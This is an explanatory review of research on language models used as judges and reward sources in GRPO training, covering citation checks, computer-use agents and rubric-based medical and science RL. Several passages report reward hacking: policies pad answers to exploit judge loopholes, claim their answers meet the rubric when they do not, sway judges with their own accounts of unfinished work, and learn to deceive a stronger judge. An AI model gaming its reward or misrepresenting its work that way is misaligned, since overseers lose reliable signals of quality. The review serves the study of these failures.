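About 43% of the citations that GPT-5.4-mini accepts are bad, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS-120B. A policy trained against GPT-5.4-mini would often get reward for unsupported citations, while one trained against GPT-OSS-120B would often get none for good citations, which Leung and colleagues think could teach it to hedge or cite less. They consider excessive strictness the main problem on this criterion, because the judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the edited claims, depending on the kind of edit. But for GPT-5.4-mini, false accepts outnumber false rejects by more than three to one, because the test contains so many bad citations.

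On relevance, all eight judges were stricter than the labels, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of citations. This may be partly due to the prompt, whose relevance criterion also covers whether the page provides supporting information for the claim, and so overlaps with the factual support criterion. A judge that applies this literally will reject the Taylor-series citation on both criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest F1 on relevance but the second-highest kappa on factual support. Its relevance scores imply that it accepted only about one of the 129 irrelevant sources and rejected nearly half of the relevant ones. Its low F1 may reflect a strict reading of an ambiguous prompt rather than poor judgment.

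The 378 disputed decisions were much harder. The six labelling models agreed with the person's final label on 38% to 85% of them for relevance, and on 43% to 67% for factual support. The ranking of the eight judges also changed. On factual support, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.750 to 0.672, while GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.671 to 0.780 and ranked first.

The disputed cases are also a check on a bias in the main results. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, which each lead on one criterion, were among the six labelling models, so they helped set the labels they were scored against on the 870 undisputed decisions. On the disputed cases, which the person decided, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Opus no longer led on factual support.

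Leung and colleagues conclude that calibrating a judge for this task does not require the most expensive model. GPT-5-mini's results support this for relevance. The evidence is weaker for factual support, because the sample has only 115 good citations and the intervals are wide. The intervals overlap, so the test could not separate the judges, but this does not show that they are equally good. All the judges scored the same pairs, so a paired comparison might have found differences that the separate intervals don't show. The whole test also used only one document.

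The judges' agreement with each other would have been a poor basis for choosing one. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed most, on 93.6% of decisions (kappa 0.86), but partly because both reject many well-supported citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores imply that it rejects about 45% of them, almost as many as GPT-OSS-120B. Switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-OSS-120B, at a fourteenth of the price, would therefore change little, but it would not fix this shared fault.

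### Computer use: small gaps overall, large gaps on hard cases

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a harder problem, deciding whether an AI agent operating a browser, phone or desktop computer had completed its task. By default, the judge sees the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Three people labelled each of 1,019 episodes, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The team also built a hard subset of 284 episodes, mostly from those disagreements.

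The table covers six of the judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects.

| Judge | Cost of judging the full set | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard subset | Hard failures accepted | Balanced accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 32.3% | 67.0% |
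| GPT-5-mini | $2.17 | 86.1% | 56.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% | 65.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 60.2% | 42.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $1.36 | 76.7% | 39.4% | 85.9% | 55.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash costs about 1/42 as much as Claude Opus 4.8. It is 2.7 points less accurate on the full set and 12.7 points less accurate on the hard subset.

Most of this larger gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash's leniency. About 70% of the hard episodes are failures, so a judge that rejected everything would match Opus's accuracy, and any lenient judge scores badly. Gemini 3 Flash accepts far more of the hard failures than Opus, but it also accepts more of the hard successes (86.0% against 69.8%). In balanced accuracy, it trails Opus by only 4.5 points.

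Under GRPO, leniency does harm only if it favours some attempts at a task over others, and there is reason to suspect that it does here. Two-thirds of the judges' mistakes were accepting an unfinished task. In one such episode, the required git status command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account of its work outweighed that evidence. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions from the input changed 22.7% of verdicts, while using a different selection of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. The judges therefore depend heavily on text that the policy would write during training.

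#### Judges that fail on the same episodes

Sun and colleagues computed Cohen's kappa for every pair among 27 judges. The top judges had a kappa of about 0.71 with one another. Sharing a vendor made little difference, as kappa averaged 0.731 within model families and 0.709 between them.

Given the mix of successes and failures, a kappa of 0.71 corresponds to about 86% raw agreement, so two judges that are each right about 90% of the time disagree on about one episode in seven. This limits what agreement can show about a judge's accuracy. A cheap judge that agreed with Claude Opus 4.8 on 86% of episodes could be just as accurate as Opus, because half of the disagreements could be Opus's mistakes.

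The same figures show that the top judges' errors overlap. If their errors were independent, both judges would be wrong on about 1% of episodes, but the kappa implies about 3%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the top judges struggle on the same hard episodes, and that adding more judges mostly repeats the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of episodes, but it is difficult to know which one.

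*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found an even stronger overlap in errors between very different kinds of model. One of its judges, Jev, is a cheap classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On all seven sets of graded criteria, the judges also agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Shared errors like these count as agreement when a team measures a weaker judge against a stronger one.

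#### OS-Shepherd

Sun and colleagues trained their own judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, because the reliable judges were expensive and the cheap ones were lenient. They had several strong judges score a large pool of episodes and kept only the roughly 85% on which the judges nearly all agreed. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 96,600 examples from this pool, then trained it further with GRPO on about 3,100 episodes, mostly failures that looked like successes.

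Training raised accuracy from 76.7% to 86.1% on the full set and from 39.4% to 60.2% on the hard subset. Much of the gain on the hard subset came from the model becoming stricter. It accepted 42.4% of hard failures, down from 85.9%, but it also rejected 33.7% of hard successes, up from 2.3%. Balanced accuracy on the hard subset rose by only 6 points, and Gemini 3 Flash remains ahead on that measure. Sun and colleagues say that the GRPO stage changed where the model errs more than how often it errs.

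A short training run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each, needs 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. They did not train an agent against OS-Shepherd-9B, so it is not known whether an agent could learn to fool it by describing failures convincingly.

### How easy items inflate agreement

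OSReward's full set contains 735 easier episodes outside its hard subset. The published accuracies imply that Claude Opus 4.8 judges about 97% of them correctly and Gemini 3 Flash about 99%. The cheap judge is therefore at least as good as the expensive one on these episodes, which make up 72% of the full set and so largely determine its average accuracy.

Agreement between two judges is an average of the same kind:

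overall agreement = share of easy items × agreement on easy items + share of hard items × agreement on hard items

Suppose two judges agree on 97% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. They would agree on 87% of items overall with OSReward's mix of easy and hard items, 79% with equal numbers of each, and 60% with only hard items. A team can therefore raise the agreement figure by sampling easier answers. Training may also make answers harder to judge, as the policy stops making obvious mistakes.

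Early work on language models as judges already showed this effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the two models being compared became less evenly matched. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* shows the effect with a single judge. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores rose from 0.47 to 0.82 when the sample included deliberately unhelpful answers, although the judge was no better at telling the ordinary answers apart.

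People also find many items hard to judge. In the three benchmarks that *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined, human raters reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of items and low consensus on another 3% to 50%, so the study compares judges with people separately at each level of consensus.

Kappa helps when one verdict is much more common than the other, but it doesn't correct for difficulty. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had six judges assess how AI agents used software tools, with and without the correct answer. Without the answer, average agreement between judges rose from 79.1% to 92.6%, and kappa from 0.419 to 0.559. The study attributes this to the prompt, which pushed the judges toward a narrower set of verdicts.

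A judge's agreement on one task can also be a poor predictor of its agreement on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth in kappa on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

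Even a sample of suitable difficulty can mislead if it mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose two judges score four answers to an easy prompt and four to a hard one, from 0 to 100:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, stronger judge | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Easy prompt, weaker judge | 70 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Hard prompt, stronger judge | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
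| Hard prompt, weaker judge | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Across all eight answers, the two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.89. With a pass mark of 50, raw agreement on verdicts is 100% and kappa is 1. But the judges rank the answers within each prompt in exactly opposite orders. The correlation is high only because both judges score the easy prompt's answers about 60 points above the hard prompt's.

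GRPO removes this shared difference when it subtracts the group's mean. On either prompt, the stronger judge's scores give answer A an advantage of +1.41 and answer D an advantage of −1.41, and the weaker judge's scores reverse the two. Training against the weaker judge would therefore train the policy to produce the answers that the stronger judge scores lowest.

Real judges are rarely this extreme, but the gap between the two kinds of agreement is common. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measured it on 5,000 prompts with four answers each, comparing GPT-5's score for every answer with a reference score supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but only 0.27 within prompts. About 81% of the variation in the reference scores, and 74% in GPT-5's, was between prompts, and this variation does not help identify the best answer to a prompt.

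The study then used the judge for best-of-N selection, which means generating several answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. It measured the result as recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

A recovery of 0% means the judge does no better than chance, and 100% means it always picks the best answer. GPT-5 recovered 21.0%, partly because it gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge ties them all, the pick is random and has an expected quality of about 0.74. Such ties are also a problem for GRPO.

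A smaller set of tests comes closest to the case of a cheap judge standing in for an expensive one. Here the reference was GPT-5.2, a stronger language model:

| Weaker judge | Correlation across prompts | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, 7 times cheaper | 0.84 | 0.54 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 35 times cheaper | 0.49 | 0.29 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, all answers from one model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 2.2% |

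Choosing with GPT-5-mini captured only about half of the possible gain, despite its high correlation of 0.84. The last row is the most like GRPO, because the same model wrote all four answers to each prompt. But it covers only 24 prompts, so its recovery figure is very uncertain.

The study compared five judges with the reference scores on a shared sample of 500 prompts. Ranking them by overall correlation, the usual measure, gave the same order as ranking them by recovery, from GPT-5.2 (0.87 and 69.4%) down to Llama 3.3 70B (0.31 and 18.6%). In this comparison, overall correlation identified the better judges, although it overstated how well each could choose the best answer.

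Some obvious remedies do little to help a judge choose the best answer. Rescaling a judge's scores to match the reference, without changing their order, raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. A team can therefore improve a judge's agreement with the reference without improving the training reward. When there were only two answers, asking the judge to compare them directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four answers, however, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% when it compared all six pairs and 26.2% when it scored each answer separately.

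None of this shows that training would fail, and the study doesn't claim that it does. Best-of-N selection uses only the top score, while GRPO uses every score in each group, over many groups. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on training translation models, argues that any reversed ranking pushes GRPO in the wrong direction. That is true of a single update, but over many updates random reversals only slow training, as long as correct rankings outnumber them. Systematic reversals can push training in the wrong direction, and a correlation within prompts can't distinguish them from random ones.

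### Why a leaderboard needs less

A leaderboard depends only on averages, so it can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. In *MCPVerse*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 250 tasks that require software tools. For tasks with a written answer, they used the open-weight QwQ-32B to compare each model's answer with the correct one, then repeated the scoring with GPT-4o. Both judges ranked the 12 models in the same order, and no model's success rate changed by more than about 1.6 points. Lei and colleagues take this as evidence that open-weight judges are reliable enough for evaluation, which is reasonable when the judge has the correct answer.

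Two judges can rank models identically and still disagree on many verdicts. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 250 verdicts for one model, with the weaker judge more lenient on 11 and stricter on 9. The model's two success rates then differ by only 0.8 points. But if the verdicts were used as rewards, any of those 20 could change which answer in a group the policy learns to repeat. Verdicts can change this often even when the same judge is rerun. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judges on the same episodes with some randomness in their output, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed while overall accuracy stayed stable.

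*ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, shows the same pattern with newer models. Two judges, from DeepSeek and Qwen, agreed on 92.76% of 9,874 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.717. They ranked the models in mostly the same order, and GPT-6.1-Sol came first under both judges and under a third.

Changing the judge is more likely to reorder models when their scores are close. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) used three judges to score every model on 1,000 tasks. A model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge. The overall order mostly held, and the few changes were mainly among the top models, whose pass rates differed by about that much. A GRPO group is usually more like those top models than a whole leaderboard, because one policy wrote all of its answers to the same prompt.

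## Medical and science answers: training against judges of different accuracy

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge that agrees more with stronger models is better to train against. They measured how often several judges agreed with a panel of frontier models, then trained the same policy against a judge with high agreement and one with much lower agreement. Training against the judge with higher agreement produced a clearly better policy. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with smaller policies and found that the choice of judge mattered much less, and that more accurate judging did not always produce a better policy.

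### Choosing two judges by agreement

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, which answered open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues collected its answers to 1,000 prompts in each field and had every candidate judge decide which rubric criteria each answer met. They compared these verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

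| Judge | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | False accepts: medicine | False accepts: science | False rejects: medicine | False rejects: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
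| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The false accepts and false rejects in this table are shares of all verdicts, so each judge's three figures for a field add up to about 100%. The false-accept rate, which counts only the unmet criteria, is higher. By the panel's standard, the untrained policy's answers to medical prompts earned about 29% of the rubric weight. If they also met about 29% of the criteria, the rates in medicine work out as follows:

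| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | 15% | 7% |
| False-reject rate | 23% | 11% |
| Share of acceptances that are wrong | 31% | 16% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini as their training judges. GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge, has open weights, but they describe it as substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini and give this as one reason why weak judges remain a common choice. They did not train against GPT-OSS-20B, which is much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B and agreed with the panel almost as often.

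They also compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or unmet by answers from older GPT-4 models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. In medicine, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, within the range of the panel's members (79.7 to 80.9), while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The results in science were similar.

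### How much of the new credit was undeserved

Within each field, the runs differed only in the training judge. Each run made five passes over the prompts, with 16 answers per prompt on each pass. Medicine had 12,519 prompts, so each medical run produced about a million judged answers.

To separate real improvement from reward hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had only just begun to receive credit. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. A criterion was newly credited if the training judge accepted it at this checkpoint but had not at the previous one. They then defined

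exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 40 of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
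|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate can be above zero even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the judge. Answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so some criteria gain credit by chance, and an imperfect judge will be wrong about some of these. About 31% of GPT-4o-mini's acceptances in medicine were already wrong before training, not far below the starting rate of 39%.

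The increase during training is better evidence. It could still happen without the policy learning to exploit the judge, because once a policy runs out of real improvements, most of the new credits it receives will be errors. But the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B also stopped improving on an outside benchmark over its last 150 steps, and its exploitation rate did not rise.

Training against GPT-4o-mini still improved the policy somewhat. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.246 to about 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it didn't show that the panel's score had stopped improving.

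### Equal at step 50, far apart by step 450

The outside benchmark was HealthBench, which has its own rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Training step | Trained against GPT-4o-mini | Trained against GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
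| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

After 50 steps, the two policies had the same score, but by step 450 the weaker judge had produced only about 62% as much improvement as the stronger one. A team that compared the judges in a 50-step pilot run would have found no reason to pay for the stronger one.

The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The paper reports a 25% loss, but its published scores give 19%. The decline is less certain than the gap between the policies, because the peak is the highest of ten measurements and so is probably partly luck, and each judge had only one training run per field. The gap appears at every checkpoint from step 100 and is widest at the last.

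### Three ways to fool a judge

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and every member of the panel refused it. They had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each failure without mentioning the subject matter, then grouped the descriptions into three kinds.

One medical criterion can illustrate all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood).

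- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion. An answer might compare the two volumes but leave out the hemodilution.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. An answer might say that blood becomes thinner in pregnancy and leave the reader to infer why.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely. An answer might say only that pregnancy changes the blood.

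The mix of these errors hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. This suggests that a better judge reduces the number of loopholes without eliminating any kind.

These disagreements are systematic, so a policy can learn to exploit them. Each kind rewards an answer for coming close to the required content, and a policy can come close to more of that content by writing longer answers. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B.

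### A check that needs no judge

Measuring the exploitation rate requires running three frontier models at every checkpoint, though a team could also check a smaller number of answers with one stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed another check, the self-internalization gap, that uses only the policy's own probabilities.

They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each test prompt. They then computed how probable the policy found each answer with and without the rubric in front of it:

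gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)], per token

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric. With its sign flipped, the gap estimates the KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

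The check works because the policy could follow a rubric before training. In medicine, the untrained policy scored 0.75 by the panel's standard with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. The 0.75 is about twice the best score that any checkpoint trained against GPT-4o-mini reached without the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). High correlations are partly expected, because both quantities rise for much of a run. The timing of the peak is a harder test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, even in the runs against GPT-4o-mini, where the training reward gave no signal to stop.

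The gap measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to detect faults in the rubric. In the medical run against GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking until the end, although the resulting policy had a serious problem.

### When the rubric leaves failures out

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare this policy's answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

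| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% goes to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

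Closer agreement with the panel would not have prevented this, because the panel also preferred the worse answers when it applied the rubric. The first premise of the argument from agreement, that the stronger judge is an acceptable reward, was therefore false with this rubric.

The overall rating fell less after training against the more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. In a comparison covering all four runs, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training against GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

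The size of the effect depends on the questions and the instructions. The prompt for judging without a rubric instructed the models to score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

### Small policies and a 3B judge

Zhang and colleagues trained two much smaller policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and science questions with rubrics. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on two sets of medical questions and two sets of science questions.

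They also varied how they questioned the judge, which they call the protocol. By default, the judge considered one criterion at a time, wrote a short critique and then answered true or false. In other runs it gave its verdict before the critique, gave only a verdict, rated each criterion from 0 to 10, or judged the whole rubric in one call. The table shows the published scores averaged over both policies and all four test sets.

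| Protocol | 3B judge | 20B judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true/false (default) | 0.341 | 0.352 | +0.011 |
| True/false, then critique | 0.359 | 0.353 | −0.007 |
| True/false only | 0.349 | 0.350 | +0.001 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.344 | 0.363 | +0.019 |
| All criteria in one call | 0.329 | 0.348 | +0.019 |

Under the default protocol, training against the larger judge produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. The biggest difference was 0.032, and repeated runs of the same setup often varied by 0.005 or more.

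Changing the order of the verdict and critique mattered as much as changing the judge. The 3B judge improved in all eight comparisons when it gave its verdict before its critique. It then matched or beat the 20B judge on every science test except one, where the 20B judge led by 0.001, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict that fits it. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with the order making little difference to the 20B judge.

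Ratings helped the 20B judge in seven of eight comparisons and the 3B judge in only three. Putting all the criteria in one call saved money but made the 3B judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric.

### Do tied rewards explain it?

The ratings are also the clearest case of less accurate judging training a better policy. When GPT-OSS-20B switched from true/false verdicts to ratings, its accuracy fell in all four combinations of policy and field, yet most of its policies improved. (The two accuracies are not strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit for ratings that came close to the average of three stronger models, while a true/false verdict was simply right or wrong.)

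The proposed explanation is that ratings produce fewer ties, and GRPO can't learn which of two tied answers is better. True/false verdicts allow only a limited number of totals, so ties are common. Under the default protocol, 26% to 38% of answer pairs within a group were tied. Ratings lowered this share in every setting.

Ties explain the results with ratings and GPT-OSS-20B, but not several other results. Ratings also reduced the 3B judge's ties, but without a consistent benefit. Giving the verdict first increased the 3B judge's ties in all four settings, in one case from 26.3% to 33.6%, yet the policies trained against it still improved.

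In the most extreme case, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Dropping the critique raised the share of tied pairs from 34.8% to 69.4% and the share of groups with no differences from 6.2% to 38.8%. The policy's scores barely changed, from 0.261 to 0.262 on HealthBench and from 0.321 to 0.323 on the other medical test. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of a single run per setting, but the results suggest that a policy can learn well from the groups that still have differences.

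Ties may do more harm when they are nearly universal. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared four judges of different sizes on the same science questions. Each judge was a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer meets a criterion.

| Size of the model under the probe | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Score of the trained policy |
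|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Agreement rose with probe size, but the probe with the highest agreement trained the worst policy. In the eight groups of late-training answers that the team inspected, the 8B probe gave nearly the same reward to every answer in a group, while the 1.7B probe still distinguished between them. Because standard GRPO scales even trivial reward differences up to full-sized advantages, the policy may have been learning from noise. The evidence is thin, with one run per judge and 100 test questions, but the gap between the 1.7B and 8B probes is large.

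*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. It proves that when a reward model gives similar rewards to most of a policy's answers, the true reward rises slowly under policy-gradient training. This can happen even with a perfectly accurate judge, because a judge can rank every pair of answers correctly while giving them nearly equal rewards. The same judge can also give clearly different rewards to one policy's answers and nearly equal rewards to another's, so no single ranking of judges holds for all policies.

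Ties can become more common as a run goes on. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge gave all eight answers full marks in 41.2% of groups after 600 steps. These ties were partly a result of reward hacking, as the policy had increasingly learned to include statements that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the required explanation was missing.

### Why the two studies differ

The evidence doesn't support policy size as the explanation, although it is the most obvious difference. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run against GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found judge hacking in policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

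Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini did more damage because it was lenient. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives some evidence that leniency is dangerous. Its experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened checking programs while an exact checker scored every answer. Training against one lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repeated run, and a second lenient checker did more harm.

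But in medicine, the direction of the errors can't explain the difference between the two judges, because false accepts made up 60% of the errors for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini made about twice as many errors of each kind. In science, false accepts were a larger share of GPT-4o-mini's errors (82%, against 70% for GPT-OSS-120B), but it also made three times as many errors overall.

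Zhang and colleagues found that a more lenient protocol, in which judges gave the verdict first, trained better policies. It made the judges accept more criteria, both rightly and wrongly, but leniency that applies equally to all the answers in a group does no harm under GRPO. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly accepted many criteria in the agreement table, but an instruction-tuned version of it was good at picking the best of several answers when it gave each one an overall score from 0 to 100.

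How quality is measured also matters. *Judging the Judges* trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions against each of five judges, including the two that Mahmoud and colleagues used, and got the opposite result to theirs. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini scored 0.339 on HealthBench, and the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.322. However, GPT-4o-mini was also the grader. When a model from another family regraded the answers, the first policy's score fell to 0.308, while the score of a policy trained against DeepSeek-V3.1 fell only from 0.338 to about 0.332. The regrading did not include the policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B, so it is not known whether that policy would have scored higher than the one trained against GPT-4o-mini. On multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, policies trained against these two judges both scored 38.4%.

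The same explanation doesn't explain Zhang and colleagues' result. Their grader, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same family as their larger training judge, so any favouritism would probably have made that judge's advantage look larger, yet the advantage was small.

Training length is the explanation with the most direct support. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the two judges looked equally good at step 50, but their HealthBench results differed by about 0.01 at steps 100 to 200 and by almost 0.04 at step 450. The runs in *Judging the Judges* lasted 100 steps and used 6,400 answers, compared with about a million in each of those medical runs. With so little training, a policy may not yet have found the judge's weaknesses.

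It is less clear whether this also explains the small differences in Zhang and colleagues' results, because they report one score per policy on each test rather than scores throughout training. Training their policies for several hundred steps against each judge, with an independent panel scoring every checkpoint, would show whether the policies trained against the 3B judge eventually fall behind.

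## Judges trained to agree with a stronger judge, and what their policies learned

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps and tracked their progress with a stronger judge. They fine-tuned most of their training judges to reproduce the stronger judge's scores, which made this a favorable test of agreement. Judges with nearly the same agreement still produced very different policies, and the policies that the stronger judge scored highest had learned to deceive it.

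### Building judges that agree

The stronger judge was GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning effort. It read a prompt and an answer and gave a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues collected about 164,000 such scores and used them to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Some of these models became non-reasoning judges, which output a score immediately. Others became reasoning judges, which write out their thinking before the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores, a step known as distillation. GRPO then trained them further, with the reward

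reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where *s* is GPT-OSS-120B's score and *ŝ* is the small judge's. A judge that gives 5 to an answer that GPT-OSS-120B scored 8 receives 0.89. This second step mainly fixed formatting. After distillation alone, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, and GRPO reduced this to less than 1%.

Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 other examples from the same collection, using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Fine-tuning raised the 14B non-reasoning judge's score from 41.7 to 87.8.

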